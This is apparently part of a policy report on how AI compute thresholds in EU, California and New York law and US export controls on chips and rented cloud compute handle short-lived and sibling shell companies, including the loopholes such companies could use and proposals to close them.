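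The law does not define "ultimate parent" or "beneficially own". A private subsidiary of a listed group fits both the rule for private companies and the rule for public ones, so it might have to provide a full list or almost nothing. The list may contain "persons or entities", which might let a developer name a holding company rather than the people who own it. The Department of Financial Services could settle all of these points through its broad power to make rules.

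The statute doesn't require a developer to list its affiliates, even though it has to add up their revenue to know whether it must register. The office could ask for that calculation without new legislation, because the statement must include "all the information required by the office". Many developers will have the calculation ready. National Law Review advises them to keep a memorandum of their affiliate revenue and computing assumptions.

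The timing works unusually well for tracking short-lived companies. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, so it can't avoid filing by dissolving before a quarterly deadline. It must renew the statement every two years, after any material change, and whenever the model changes owners. In Example B, however, the checkpoint is still below 10^26 at both handovers, so it isn't yet a frontier model and neither handover would trigger a new filing, though a later sale of the finished model would.

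Enforcement is weaker. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A company that exists for 30 days would owe at most $30,000 in daily penalties, compared with $48 million in rent. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state plans to act against developers that fail to register.

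The office will publish a list of the developers that have registered. The law withholds only the developers' contact details, so the office may be free to publish the owners' names too, but it doesn't have to. Either way, a statement would have to name the owner of the companies in Example B only if her companies had earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The rule would therefore reveal a lot about established private laboratories, but probably nothing about a well-funded newcomer that hasn't earned that much.

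### Example B under the three laws

| | Compute counted for the finished model | Company that must answer for it | Effect of having no past revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1.03 × 10^26, ten times the threshold | Whoever places the model on the EU market | The duties still apply, but the maximum fine is €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | 1.03 × 10^26, just over the threshold | Unclear, because no company used 10^26 itself | The company is large only if its affiliates earned more than $500 million |
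| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 1.03 × 10^26, just over the threshold | Probably the three companies as a group acting in concert | As in California, and a developer that isn't large doesn't have to register its owners |

A fourth law, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Infobae and The Paypers describe it as similar to California's, with independent compliance audits added. Neither gives the law's definitions, so a developer shouldn't assume that its affiliate test matches the others. The audits could help if auditors check whether a developer's compute total includes the compute used to train the checkpoint it started from.

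The state rules may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. If a court or Congress set these laws aside, the United States would have no general compute thresholds for AI developers, because the federal ones are already gone.

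### The federal duties that ended in 2025

The federal thresholds came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, the most powerful models. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

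The order, like the 2024 proposal that followed it, also covered holders of large computing clusters, whether or not they trained a model. They had to report each cluster's location and computing power. None of the laws in the table has a similar requirement. Such a requirement matters for short-lived companies because an owner of machines usually outlasts its tenants. When Companies 1, 2 and 3 have all dissolved, the firm that rented them the cluster still has the contracts and payment records.

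The possession threshold of 10^20 operations a second was too high to cover the cluster in Example B. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, and the cluster has 33,000. Yet that cluster could produce a model above the training threshold in three months. The 2024 proposal kept the same computing speed and never became final. A legislator who revived the idea could make the two thresholds consistent by setting the possession threshold at the smallest cluster that can finish a covered run in, say, six months. For 10^26 FLOP at the chip speed in Example B, that is about 16,000 H100s.

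### How much of a project to count

A company must also know which compute to count, because this can determine whether it reaches the reporting threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, recommends counting all of a project's compute. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, recommended a narrower count in 2024. According to the paper, the forum's guidance covers only end-to-end training and lets the method vary with context. The guidance excludes versions of the model that the developer trained and then abandoned, as well as calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

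There is a reasonable case for the narrower count. Lawmakers use compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and repeating calculations or training a version that is later abandoned doesn't make the released model more capable. If that compute counted, a developer with inefficient software could cross a threshold before a more efficient rival with a better model.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier oppose these exclusions because they make the count easy to game. For example, if chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a run and a third of those are repeats, the full count is above the American threshold, but the count without repeats is 8 × 10^25, which is below it. Only the developer knows how many operations were repeats, so an outsider with the cluster's records couldn't easily check the lower figure.

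Distillation, which is easy to spread over several companies, causes a larger dispute. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose one company trains a teacher with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and its sister company then trains a student with 2 × 10^25. The project has used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but both models stay under 10^26 if each is counted separately. The three researchers point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers.

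They would include the teacher's training, and they report that the European Commission's draft guidelines took the same position. New York's present law probably doesn't cover the case, because a student trained from scratch isn't obviously a modification of its teacher. The original version covered it by treating a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute had cost more than $5 million. The legislature later repealed the article and replaced it with one that lacks this provision, so the amended law is easier to avoid through distillation.

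A full count is also more work, and the last company in a chain may not have its predecessors' records. The researchers would therefore allow reasonable estimates but require an itemised report that an auditor can check. The report would list each activity's calculation, total and any use of open resources. Company 3 would then need a separate line for the checkpoint it started from, which a regulator would want to examine.

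They also define a developer broadly, so that one developer "can encompass multiple legal entities in formal partnership". They say this is meant to stop partners from splitting a model's development among themselves. They exclude open models, but suggest still counting anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Together, these two rules would catch partners who publish a checkpoint and then download it again.

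This doesn't work for Example B because of the word "formal". Sister companies don't need a partnership agreement, because their owner can tell each of them what to do. If Company 1 publishes its checkpoint and Company 2 downloads it, they may have no contract with each other. New York's "acting in concert" is better wording, and a common-control test would remove the need to prove coordination. The researchers acknowledge that detailed standards will still have to deal with collaborative development.

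### Regulating the business instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a Carnegie Endowment paper, would avoid most of these counting disputes by applying the law to large AI businesses. They note that a compute threshold forces lawmakers to decide questions such as whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether an experimental technique counts if it achieved nothing. States could answer differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in the next. Developers would also have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training practices to find out whether they had.

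They also object that compute has become a poorer guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many risks also don't come from a single model. For example, a developer may guard its research secrets badly or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change constantly and whose regulators supervise the whole firm. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a drug changes little once it is on the market.

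A spending test is also easier to check, since regulators can verify invoices more easily than FLOP, but it depends even more on finding the related companies. A model's total compute includes all its earlier training, whoever owned it at the time, so the total for Company 3's finished model includes the compute used by Companies 1 and 2. But spending is recorded in the accounts of the company that paid, so when Company 1 dissolves, its $48 million drops out of any total that counts only companies still in business. Compute per model is therefore the better trigger for short-lived companies, while the Carnegie approach is more useful for deciding what a developer must do once the law applies.

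Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for that combination. They describe, as a possible intermediate step, a law that would apply to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and then regulate the whole business. California and New York have since passed laws close to this design, but most duties in those laws also depend on the revenue test. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would make the thresholds independent, so that either high compute or high cost would be enough. They argue that a developer can trade one for the other, for instance by replacing expensive human-written data with cheap machine-generated data that takes more compute to produce. An independent compute threshold would also cover a new company with no revenue.

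Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating only the largest businesses would miss dangerous models from smaller ones if the capabilities needed to build them spread, and say they have no very good answer to this. Their conclusion uses the phrase "related entities acting in concert", and New York's legislature used almost the same words in its definition of a person. No court has yet decided how much contact between two companies is enough to meet this wording.

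## Following chips and rented capacity under US export controls

US export controls can restrict a company without any evidence that it acted in concert with another. They apply to American technology even after it has left the United States. A supplier needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip to a restricted company. A foreign owner needs a licence to pass the chip to a restricted company in another foreign country (a reexport) or in the same country (an in-country transfer). The controls are meant to keep technology away from particular countries and companies, not to count compute, but a seller still has to work out who is behind a buyer.

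US export controls restrict companies by name on the Entity List, by ownership under the Affiliates Rule, or by where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Restrictions by name are least effective against a new company because it isn't on any list yet. The ownership and headquarters tests can apply from the day it forms.

### Restriction by name

The Bureau of Industry and Security can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials from several departments vote on each addition, which takes effect when the government publishes it.

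This standard lets the bureau act on a risk without proving a violation, but officials still have to gather facts about each company. In the two years between the start of the Megaspeed inquiry and the listing, one owner could have run two dozen companies one after another, each for 30 days. The newest might still have existed when the listing appeared, but under a name nobody had investigated.

The bureau can also list an address. In June 2024 it listed eight addresses in Hong Kong that it associated with shell companies. Suppliers then needed a licence to send controlled goods to any company at those addresses, including companies formed there later. The method is crude because honest companies may share a listed address, and dishonest ones can cheaply move to another.

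### Restriction by ownership

To apply the Affiliates Rule's 50 per cent test to a foreign company, a seller adds up the stakes of all listed owners and follows ownership down a chain of companies. In this table, A and B are listed, and X and Y are foreign companies that don't appear on any list.

| Shareholdings | How the rule counts them | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 30% of X, and B owns 20% | 30% + 20% = 50% | X |
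| A owns 30% of X, and B owns 19% | 30% + 19% = 49% | None |
| A owns 50% of X, and X owns 50% of Y | The rule covers X, so X's half of Y counts in full | X and Y |
| A owns 49% of X, and X owns all of Y | A's stake is too small to cover X, so nothing passes down to Y | None |
| A owns 60% of X. X owns 30% of Y, and B owns 20% | The rule covers X, so 30% + 20% = 50% of Y | X and Y |

The third row shows how the Affiliates Rule differs from the EU's method for beneficial owners, which would multiply the stakes and give A only 25 per cent of Y. The Affiliates Rule would restrict the company at the bottom of a chain of five 50 per cent holdings, even though A's share of its profits would be about 3 per cent. But if A's stake in the first company dropped to 49 per cent, the rule would no longer cover any of the five.

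A seller who relies on ownership registers could easily get the first row wrong. Most registers record only people who hold about 25 per cent or more, so A's stake might be recorded but B's 20 per cent would not. The seller would see 30 per cent and conclude that X was unrestricted. Anyone applying the 50 per cent test needs the full list of shareholders.

Under the rule, a seller who knows that a listed party owns part of a company, but can't find out how much, has to settle the question before shipping or apply for a licence. A large minority stake or a shared director is also a warning sign that the seller should investigate. A company with no ownership records would therefore struggle to buy, but only if the seller already knew about the listed owner, since otherwise the seller would have no reason to investigate.

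The test measures ownership, so it doesn't cover a company that a listed party controls through a loan, a contract or a relative who holds the shares. It also applies only to foreign companies, so it would not have covered the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The four sibling companies in Example A show the rule's main advantage. If their owner were on the Entity List and the companies were foreign, the rule would cover all four and any others she formed later.

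None of this is currently in force, because the bureau suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after a trade truce between the United States and China. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to a list of later federal notices in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Until then, a subsidiary that isn't on the list can generally buy controlled goods even if a listed company owns all of it, as long as the seller has no reason to expect the goods to go to the parent. Compliance officers should still collect shareholder lists now, because the rule could return with little warning.

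### Restriction by headquarters

The headquarters test applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group contains 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The test doesn't depend on a list or an ownership percentage, so a subsidiary that a Beijing company forms in Singapore is restricted as soon as it exists.

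According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the test dates from November 2023. It applies wherever the subsidiary is, and an earlier text of the regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating outside the restricted countries. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, moved part of the requirement to another section of the regulations. Four months later the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which requirements still applied. In May 2026 it confirmed that exporters still needed licences for companies covered by the test.

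The test is weaker when there is no parent company. Suppose a man in Shanghai directly owns four companies registered in Singapore. None has a parent company in China, and each can give a Singapore office as its headquarters. An investigator could argue that the real headquarters is wherever the owner makes decisions, but would need evidence of how he runs the companies. If he put a Shanghai holding company above the four, the test would clearly cover them.

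### A threshold for rented compute

Under these tests, a Chinese company could not buy restricted chips without a licence, but it could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the phrase "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

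A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, access to a total of more than 12 million TPP "to or for" restricted companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
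|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is far below the scale that AI laws address. At the speed used in Example B, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The chips alone would draw about half a megawatt, so nobody could recognise such a customer from the data centre's electricity use. In May 2025 the bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 14,000 H100s.

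Because TPP measures capacity rather than use, the length of the rental doesn't appear to matter. A restricted company that rented the whole cluster in Example B would have access from its first day to 522 million TPP, more than 43 times the threshold. It couldn't avoid the rule by closing after 30 days or passing the work to a sibling company. This makes capacity a better basis than accumulated FLOP for a rule about short-lived customers. But a restricted company that stayed at 700 H100s could train indefinitely without reaching the threshold.

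The rescinded Diffusion Rule had a much larger allowance. It let a supplier send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to "any individual ultimate consignee" without an individual licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. If four sibling companies each counted as a separate consignee, together they could have received nearly 6,800. Companies with a parent in a restricted country could not use the allowance, but a per-company limit still gives other owners a reason to form more companies. The new threshold instead applies to what a data centre provides.

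The count also covers "linked data centres", separate sites that share computing resources and workloads as a single system. The link can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's capacity across connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers. That would make the customers easier to count, but it might also let an operator treat isolated sites as separate data centres, each with its own allowance.

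### Whether the rule adds up what subsidiaries rent

In Example A, four siblings share 1,000 H100s, totalling 15.8 million TPP. Suppose their ultimate parent is in China and they rent all the chips from one data centre in Norway. Each sibling rents only 3.96 million TPP, so the result depends on whether the rule adds their capacity together.

Lawyers describe the count differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as covering access by companies within the rule's scope at one data centre or across linked ones. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) likewise refers to TPP made available to "covered entities". But another article in the National Law Review (2026) describes access for "a company", which could mean a separate 12 million for each subsidiary.

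The plural reading is more convincing. The bureau's summary refers to data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute to companies" with headquarters in the restricted countries, and the threshold describes the data centre's activity rather than any one customer's holding. On this reading, the Norwegian centre exceeds the threshold and its suppliers need a licence. Four unrelated Chinese companies with the same combined access as the four siblings would also put the centre over the threshold.

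The singular reading would let a parent rent any amount of compute by forming enough subsidiaries, which the bureau almost certainly didn't intend. Still, a rule that depends on this point should state it outright, and operators can ask about it during the comment period. In the meantime, an operator that gave each subsidiary its own allowance would be taking a serious risk.

The plural reading doesn't solve everything, because the siblings can go to different data centres:

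| How the siblings get 250 H100s each | TPP counted together | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| They buy the chips | There is no threshold | Yes, for every chip |
| They rent from one data centre outside the US | 15.8 million | Yes, on the plural reading |
| They rent from four linked data centres outside the US | 15.8 million | Yes, on the plural reading |
| They rent from four unlinked data centres outside the US | 3.96 million at each | Not under the new threshold |
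| They rent from a data centre inside the US | None | No |

The first row shows how much stronger the headquarters test is when a company buys chips. However the parent divides the order, each subsidiary needs a licence for its first chip.

The fourth row is the most useful to someone who wants to evade the rule. Four unrelated operators would each see a modest customer, and each could honestly report that it was well below the threshold. The siblings might then combine the four sites themselves, using training methods that need little communication between groups of chips. The bureau would have to decide whether a customer's own software makes the data centres "linked", but the operators might never know that the sites had been combined.

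An older rule, section 744.23, may cover some of these cases. It requires a licence for exports "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The bureau now reads this as covering a data centre if such an entity is its "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user", according to the rule's introduction, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No TPP threshold applies. If one sibling rented 250 of the 400 H100s at a small data centre, it would use 62.5 per cent of the compute and the centre would need a licence for its chips. If it rented 250 at a data centre with 1,000 H100s, it would use 25 per cent and fall outside this test. An owner could therefore avoid both tests by renting from large, unconnected data centres.

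In the last row, the chips are in Virginia and have never left the country, so the export rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them from abroad. Any limit on such rentals would have to come from other law, such as rules on how cloud providers check their customers.

### Renting for somebody else

A restricted group can rent computing capacity through a company it doesn't own. For example, it can hire a newly formed British company with British shareholders to train a model, and neither the 50 per cent test nor the headquarters test would reveal the group's involvement.

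The words "to or for" in § 744.24 are meant to cover this. According to Holland & Knight, they apply to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. An investigator can then look at who receives the trained model. The evidence might be a service contract, a payment from the group or a copy of the model on the group's computers, and the group would still have some of it after the British company dissolved.

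The last category could be very broad. A European developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells access to its model worldwide may have Chinese customers. If selling to them counts as "providing" a model, the data centre's supplier might need a licence because of customers it has never dealt with. A sensible reading would require a closer connection between the rented compute and the restricted company, but the bureau should say what that connection is.

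The bureau reads the older rule as also covering a restricted company that buys the hardware "directly or indirectly". That could matter for customers who pay in advance, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex did at Megaspeed. An investigator could argue that such a customer is the indirect purchaser, even though the data-centre company holds title. The customer would reply that it was only securing future capacity, as many honest customers do.

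### What a seller has to learn about the renters

The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which the export regulations define to include awareness of a high probability of that use. Under a note to the new section, a seller that wants to show it had no knowledge is expected to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers and be able to produce them. This removes most of the advantage a seller might gain by asking as little as possible.

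Nvidia, or a company that builds servers with its chips, has to find out who rents from its data centre customer. The checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons located in a restricted country. According to the rule's introduction, as quoted in National Law Review, this is to stop companies from avoiding the controls "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have knowledge and must resolve the problem before shipping.

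These checks go further than the headquarters test. They would identify the man in Shanghai who directly owns four Singapore companies, because he is located in China. It is less clear what the seller should then do, since the licence requirement refers to where companies and their ultimate parents are headquartered. Holland & Knight thinks the note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If it does, his companies would count as restricted; otherwise, he would be a warning sign but not a sufficient reason to require a licence.

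The question about location would not identify the same man if he lived in Singapore. A customer form should therefore ask where each owner lives, who appoints the directors and who pays the bills. It should also require the customer to commit to reporting changes, because the answers may be out of date within a month.

The presumption helps when a company doesn't disclose its owner, but not when it lies convincingly. A month-old company can name a nominee as its owner, and a data centre in a hurry to rent out idle chips may accept the answer. A seller who receives only the data centre's summary would learn even less. It is better to ask for evidence that a nominee would find hard to invent, such as the source of the first payment or the name of the contract's guarantor.

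If a company rents capacity for 30 days and then dissolves, the seller will probably still have records of its customer checks, because US export regulations generally require companies to keep records for five years. Unlike an ownership register, these records would also link the company to a particular data centre, but the bureau would still need to know which seller to ask.

The rule exempts compute that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products for an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to the bureau. The exemption is reasonable, but the same chips can train a language model when they aren't ranking products. An operator that can't see what its customers run would rely heavily on their word.

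### When a new renter arrives

A data centre may buy its chips once every few years, while its renters change every month. A check at the time of the sale would miss Company 2 and Company 3 in Example B because they didn't exist yet.

The rule treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. Whoever has the chips then needs a licence. This applies even to a data-centre operator that had no part in importing them, and WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for operators headquartered in the United States. A supplier that ships the chips without a licence must generally tell the buyer about this requirement.

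Suppose a 33,000-chip cluster in Norway has had only European customers, and a new company with a Chinese parent wants to rent all of it for 30 days. The operator needs a licence before the rental starts. The US government can take 90 days or sometimes longer to decide, so a company that plans to exist for only a month may dissolve before the answer arrives. This delay is a serious inconvenience for honest customers, and it gives the operator good reason to refuse any restricted company that can't wait.

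None of this works unless the operator notices the change. If a renter's shares pass to a Chinese group on day 10, the chips, the contract and the customer's name all stay the same. An operator that checks ownership only at the start would not know it now needed a licence. Contracts could require renters to report a change of control before it takes effect and let the operator suspend access if they don't.

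Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define the "significant" amount of compute that triggers the requirement, though the bureau seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. Data centres without a licence may "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster.

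A short-lived customer could finish a training run during the transition. A 90-day run that began on 18 November 2026 would end on 15 February 2027, two days before the deadline. If the customer used most of the data centre's compute, the bureau could still rely on its interpretation of the older rule. Otherwise, the run might end before the operator had to obtain anything.

### Monthly reports on shipments

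The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for dealings among certain preapproved companies. Shipments to the first five countries are exempt if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States.

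The supplier has to report each month on shipments under the exception. The second National Law Review article lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product name, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date.

These reports come closer to a ledger of who holds AI chips than anything in the AI laws of the EU, California or New York. Suppose the four siblings in Example A were Malaysian companies with an American parent. Their supplier would report four shipments of 250 H100s, each with the same ultimate parent, and the bureau could add them up to 1,000 without knowing anything else about the group. The reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so the bureau would often receive them while a 30-day company was still open or had just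 closed.

Relying on the parent's name is also a weakness. If an American woman owned the four companies directly, the form might list four different companies as ultimate parents, and the bureau would need another source to find her. Adding beneficial owners to the form would solve this with little extra work, because the supplier already collects ownership information for other parts of the rule.

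The reports' listed contents don't include serial numbers. A report of 250 H100s in March and another of 250 in June could describe 500 chips or the same 250 after a resale. The names of the parties and the dates would usually help distinguish these cases, but not if the company that resold the chips had dissolved and kept no records. The reports also don't cover renters as such, because renters receive no shipment.

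The exception also depends on the company's status at the time of the transaction. If the American parent sold one of its Malaysian subsidiaries to a local investor the next month, the subsidiary would still hold the chips. The sale of shares may not count as a transfer of the chips, so it might not trigger a new report. A short requirement to report changes of ultimate parent would keep the earlier entries accurate.

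### Chip designers on an approved list

A manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways. The new rule removes some of these options if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a restricted country or one of the five high-risk countries. It also requires a licence, whatever the destination, to supply some of these chips for a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized".

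A sale can generally go ahead if the buyer isn't on the Entity List, which suits a new company that nobody has heard of, but under a list of approved designers, the manufacturer has to stop and apply for a licence if the designer isn't listed. Prosecutors and reporters suspect that small intermediaries have ordered chips for blacklisted groups in other parts of the chip trade. An intermediary that tried this under the approved list would first have to pass a review.

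An approved list of chip designers burdens honest newcomers. Holland & Knight says designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a group of allied countries can't qualify as authorised, and it expects immediate disruption for companies in Israel. The list is practical because advanced chips have few manufacturers and few designers. Applying the same approach to everyone who rents a server would be much harder, but a regulator could use it for the few customers who rent thousands of chips.

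### The dispute over legal authority

The bureau advised companies in January 2009, and again in 2014, that the export regulations didn't apply to renting out computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the bureau's reasoning that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

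Congress has considered a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to technologies such as AI chips. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but by 18 November it had not become law. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A company challenging the rule would point this out.

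The bureau can reasonably reply that the new section requires a licence for supplying hardware that will go to a particular use, not directly for a cloud contract. Export law has long restricted goods by their use, and the regulations already treated a change of use or user within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. An agency can also support a bill that clarifies its authority without conceding that it has none.

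The reply is strongest for a new shipment of chips to a data centre that already has large Chinese customers. It is much weaker for chips that a foreign operator owns and that arrived lawfully years ago, when only the user has changed. The second case matters most for short-lived renters. If a court accepted the rule only for new shipments, a data centre could pass the check when it bought its chips and then rent them to anyone.

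The bureau maintains that its older control "is not, and has never been" limited to restricted companies that receive the chips themselves, and it advises companies that broke the rule, as it now explains it, to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier data-centre projects contestable. A company facing a penalty for a 2024 rental could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to argue that it had no fair warning. It could also cite the bureau's May guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), in which the bureau said that the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators following the export rules to stop using their chips.

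The export control statute also makes the bureau harder to sue, because it exempts the bureau's actions from much of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A court could still hear a claim that the bureau had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but the exemption makes an early ruling less likely. Operators may have to comply with a rule for years without a court having ruled on its limits.

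### Whether the bureau can enforce the rule

The bureau would need to identify customers in data centres around the world, and it has few people to do this. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security reported that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The number of officers may have changed, but even ten could not check the monthly tenants of every large data centre in the region.

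Licensing also takes staff. In 2025 the bureau estimated that ending special privileges for three chip plants in China would lead to about 1,000 more licence applications a year, according to PolicyRisk. The new rule requires case-by-case review for data centres anywhere abroad and adds five countries to the licensing system. If the queue grows, operators with restricted customers will either turn them away or serve them without a licence.

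The rule makes up for this partly by relying on sellers. Advanced chips come from a handful of companies, and a data centre that wants the next generation of chips has good reason to answer its supplier's questions. The penalties also fall on companies that tend to stay in business. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a violation involving a $48 million rental could bring a fine of up to $96 million if the rental counts as the transaction. That is a deterrent to the operator even if the renter has dissolved and can pay nothing.

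Sellers still want to make the sale, and they lose much of their influence once the chips arrive, because an operator that doesn't expect to buy again can ignore later questions. The bureau can respond with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to send specified goods to certain persons or destinations. It can send one to a supplier without first adding the customer to the Entity List, so these letters are probably its fastest tool against a newly formed company, once it knows the company's name.

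Enforcement also depends on whether the government wants it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it. The bureau must therefore process licences and investigate violations under a rule that it publicly attributes to others.

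The rule's summary mentions import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats might persuade Malaysia or Singapore to inspect data centres that American officers can't visit. Local authorities can demand a tenant list, enter a building and compare the machines with the invoices. These checks would do more to find a company that exists for a month than adding another name to a US list.

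## Registering data centres and chips, and checking cloud customers

Inspectors can compare machines with invoices only if they know where the data centre is and what should be inside it. Buildings and chips are good starting points for a register because they still exist after the company that owns them dissolves. Cloud providers also still have a customer's bills after the account closes. Governments have begun or proposed to collect records of data centres, chips and cloud customers, mostly to manage electricity or stop smuggling, so a regulator who wants to know who owns compute has to combine these records.

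### Data-centre reports in the EU

The EU already collects reports on data centres to save energy. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a more detailed regulation of 2024 cover data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Each spring, operators report on the previous calendar year. They list each data centre's owner, operator, municipality, opening date and type, as well as its electricity and water use, waste heat, and server and storage capacity. They don't have to report the number of AI chips.

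NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 50 servers, with 400 chips, are enough to reach the 500-kilowatt threshold. If the four siblings in Example A kept their 1,000 H100s in one building, its operator would have to report, even though the chips are divided among four companies. If each sibling had its own small building with 32 servers, none of the buildings would reach the threshold.

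These reports name the owner of the data centre. In a colocation data centre, customers install and manage their own machines, so a company that keeps 250 H100s in a rented room doesn't appear. If a site like Meta's Hyperion were in the EU, its report would name the joint venture as the owner and probably Meta as the operator. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the venture owned the chips.

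Outsiders can see very little of this. The directive requires data centres to publish much of the information, except trade secrets, but the 2024 regulation makes individual reports to the European database confidential. The public gets totals for each country and for the EU. The European Commission, which also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has the names. But it collects the reports for energy policy, so lawmakers would probably need to authorise using them to track compute.

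The United States appears to have no equivalent federal register. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, began an emergency survey of electricity use by cryptocurrency miners, who, like data centre operators, run warehouses full of computers. The industry sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. It has since explored ways to survey data centres, but it would have little reason to ask who owns the chips in a survey about energy.

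### Malaysia's plan to count imported chips

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a disclosure law. Companies planning data centres would have to name the operators, give the locations and state how many GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) they are bringing into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that data centres would disclose their electricity use, and that the government wants to know which large cloud companies are behind each site. Of 117 approved projects, 55 had begun operating.

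Johari later said the duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. His ministry didn't yet have details of the operators' customers in China and was collecting them. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027, so the final duties could differ.

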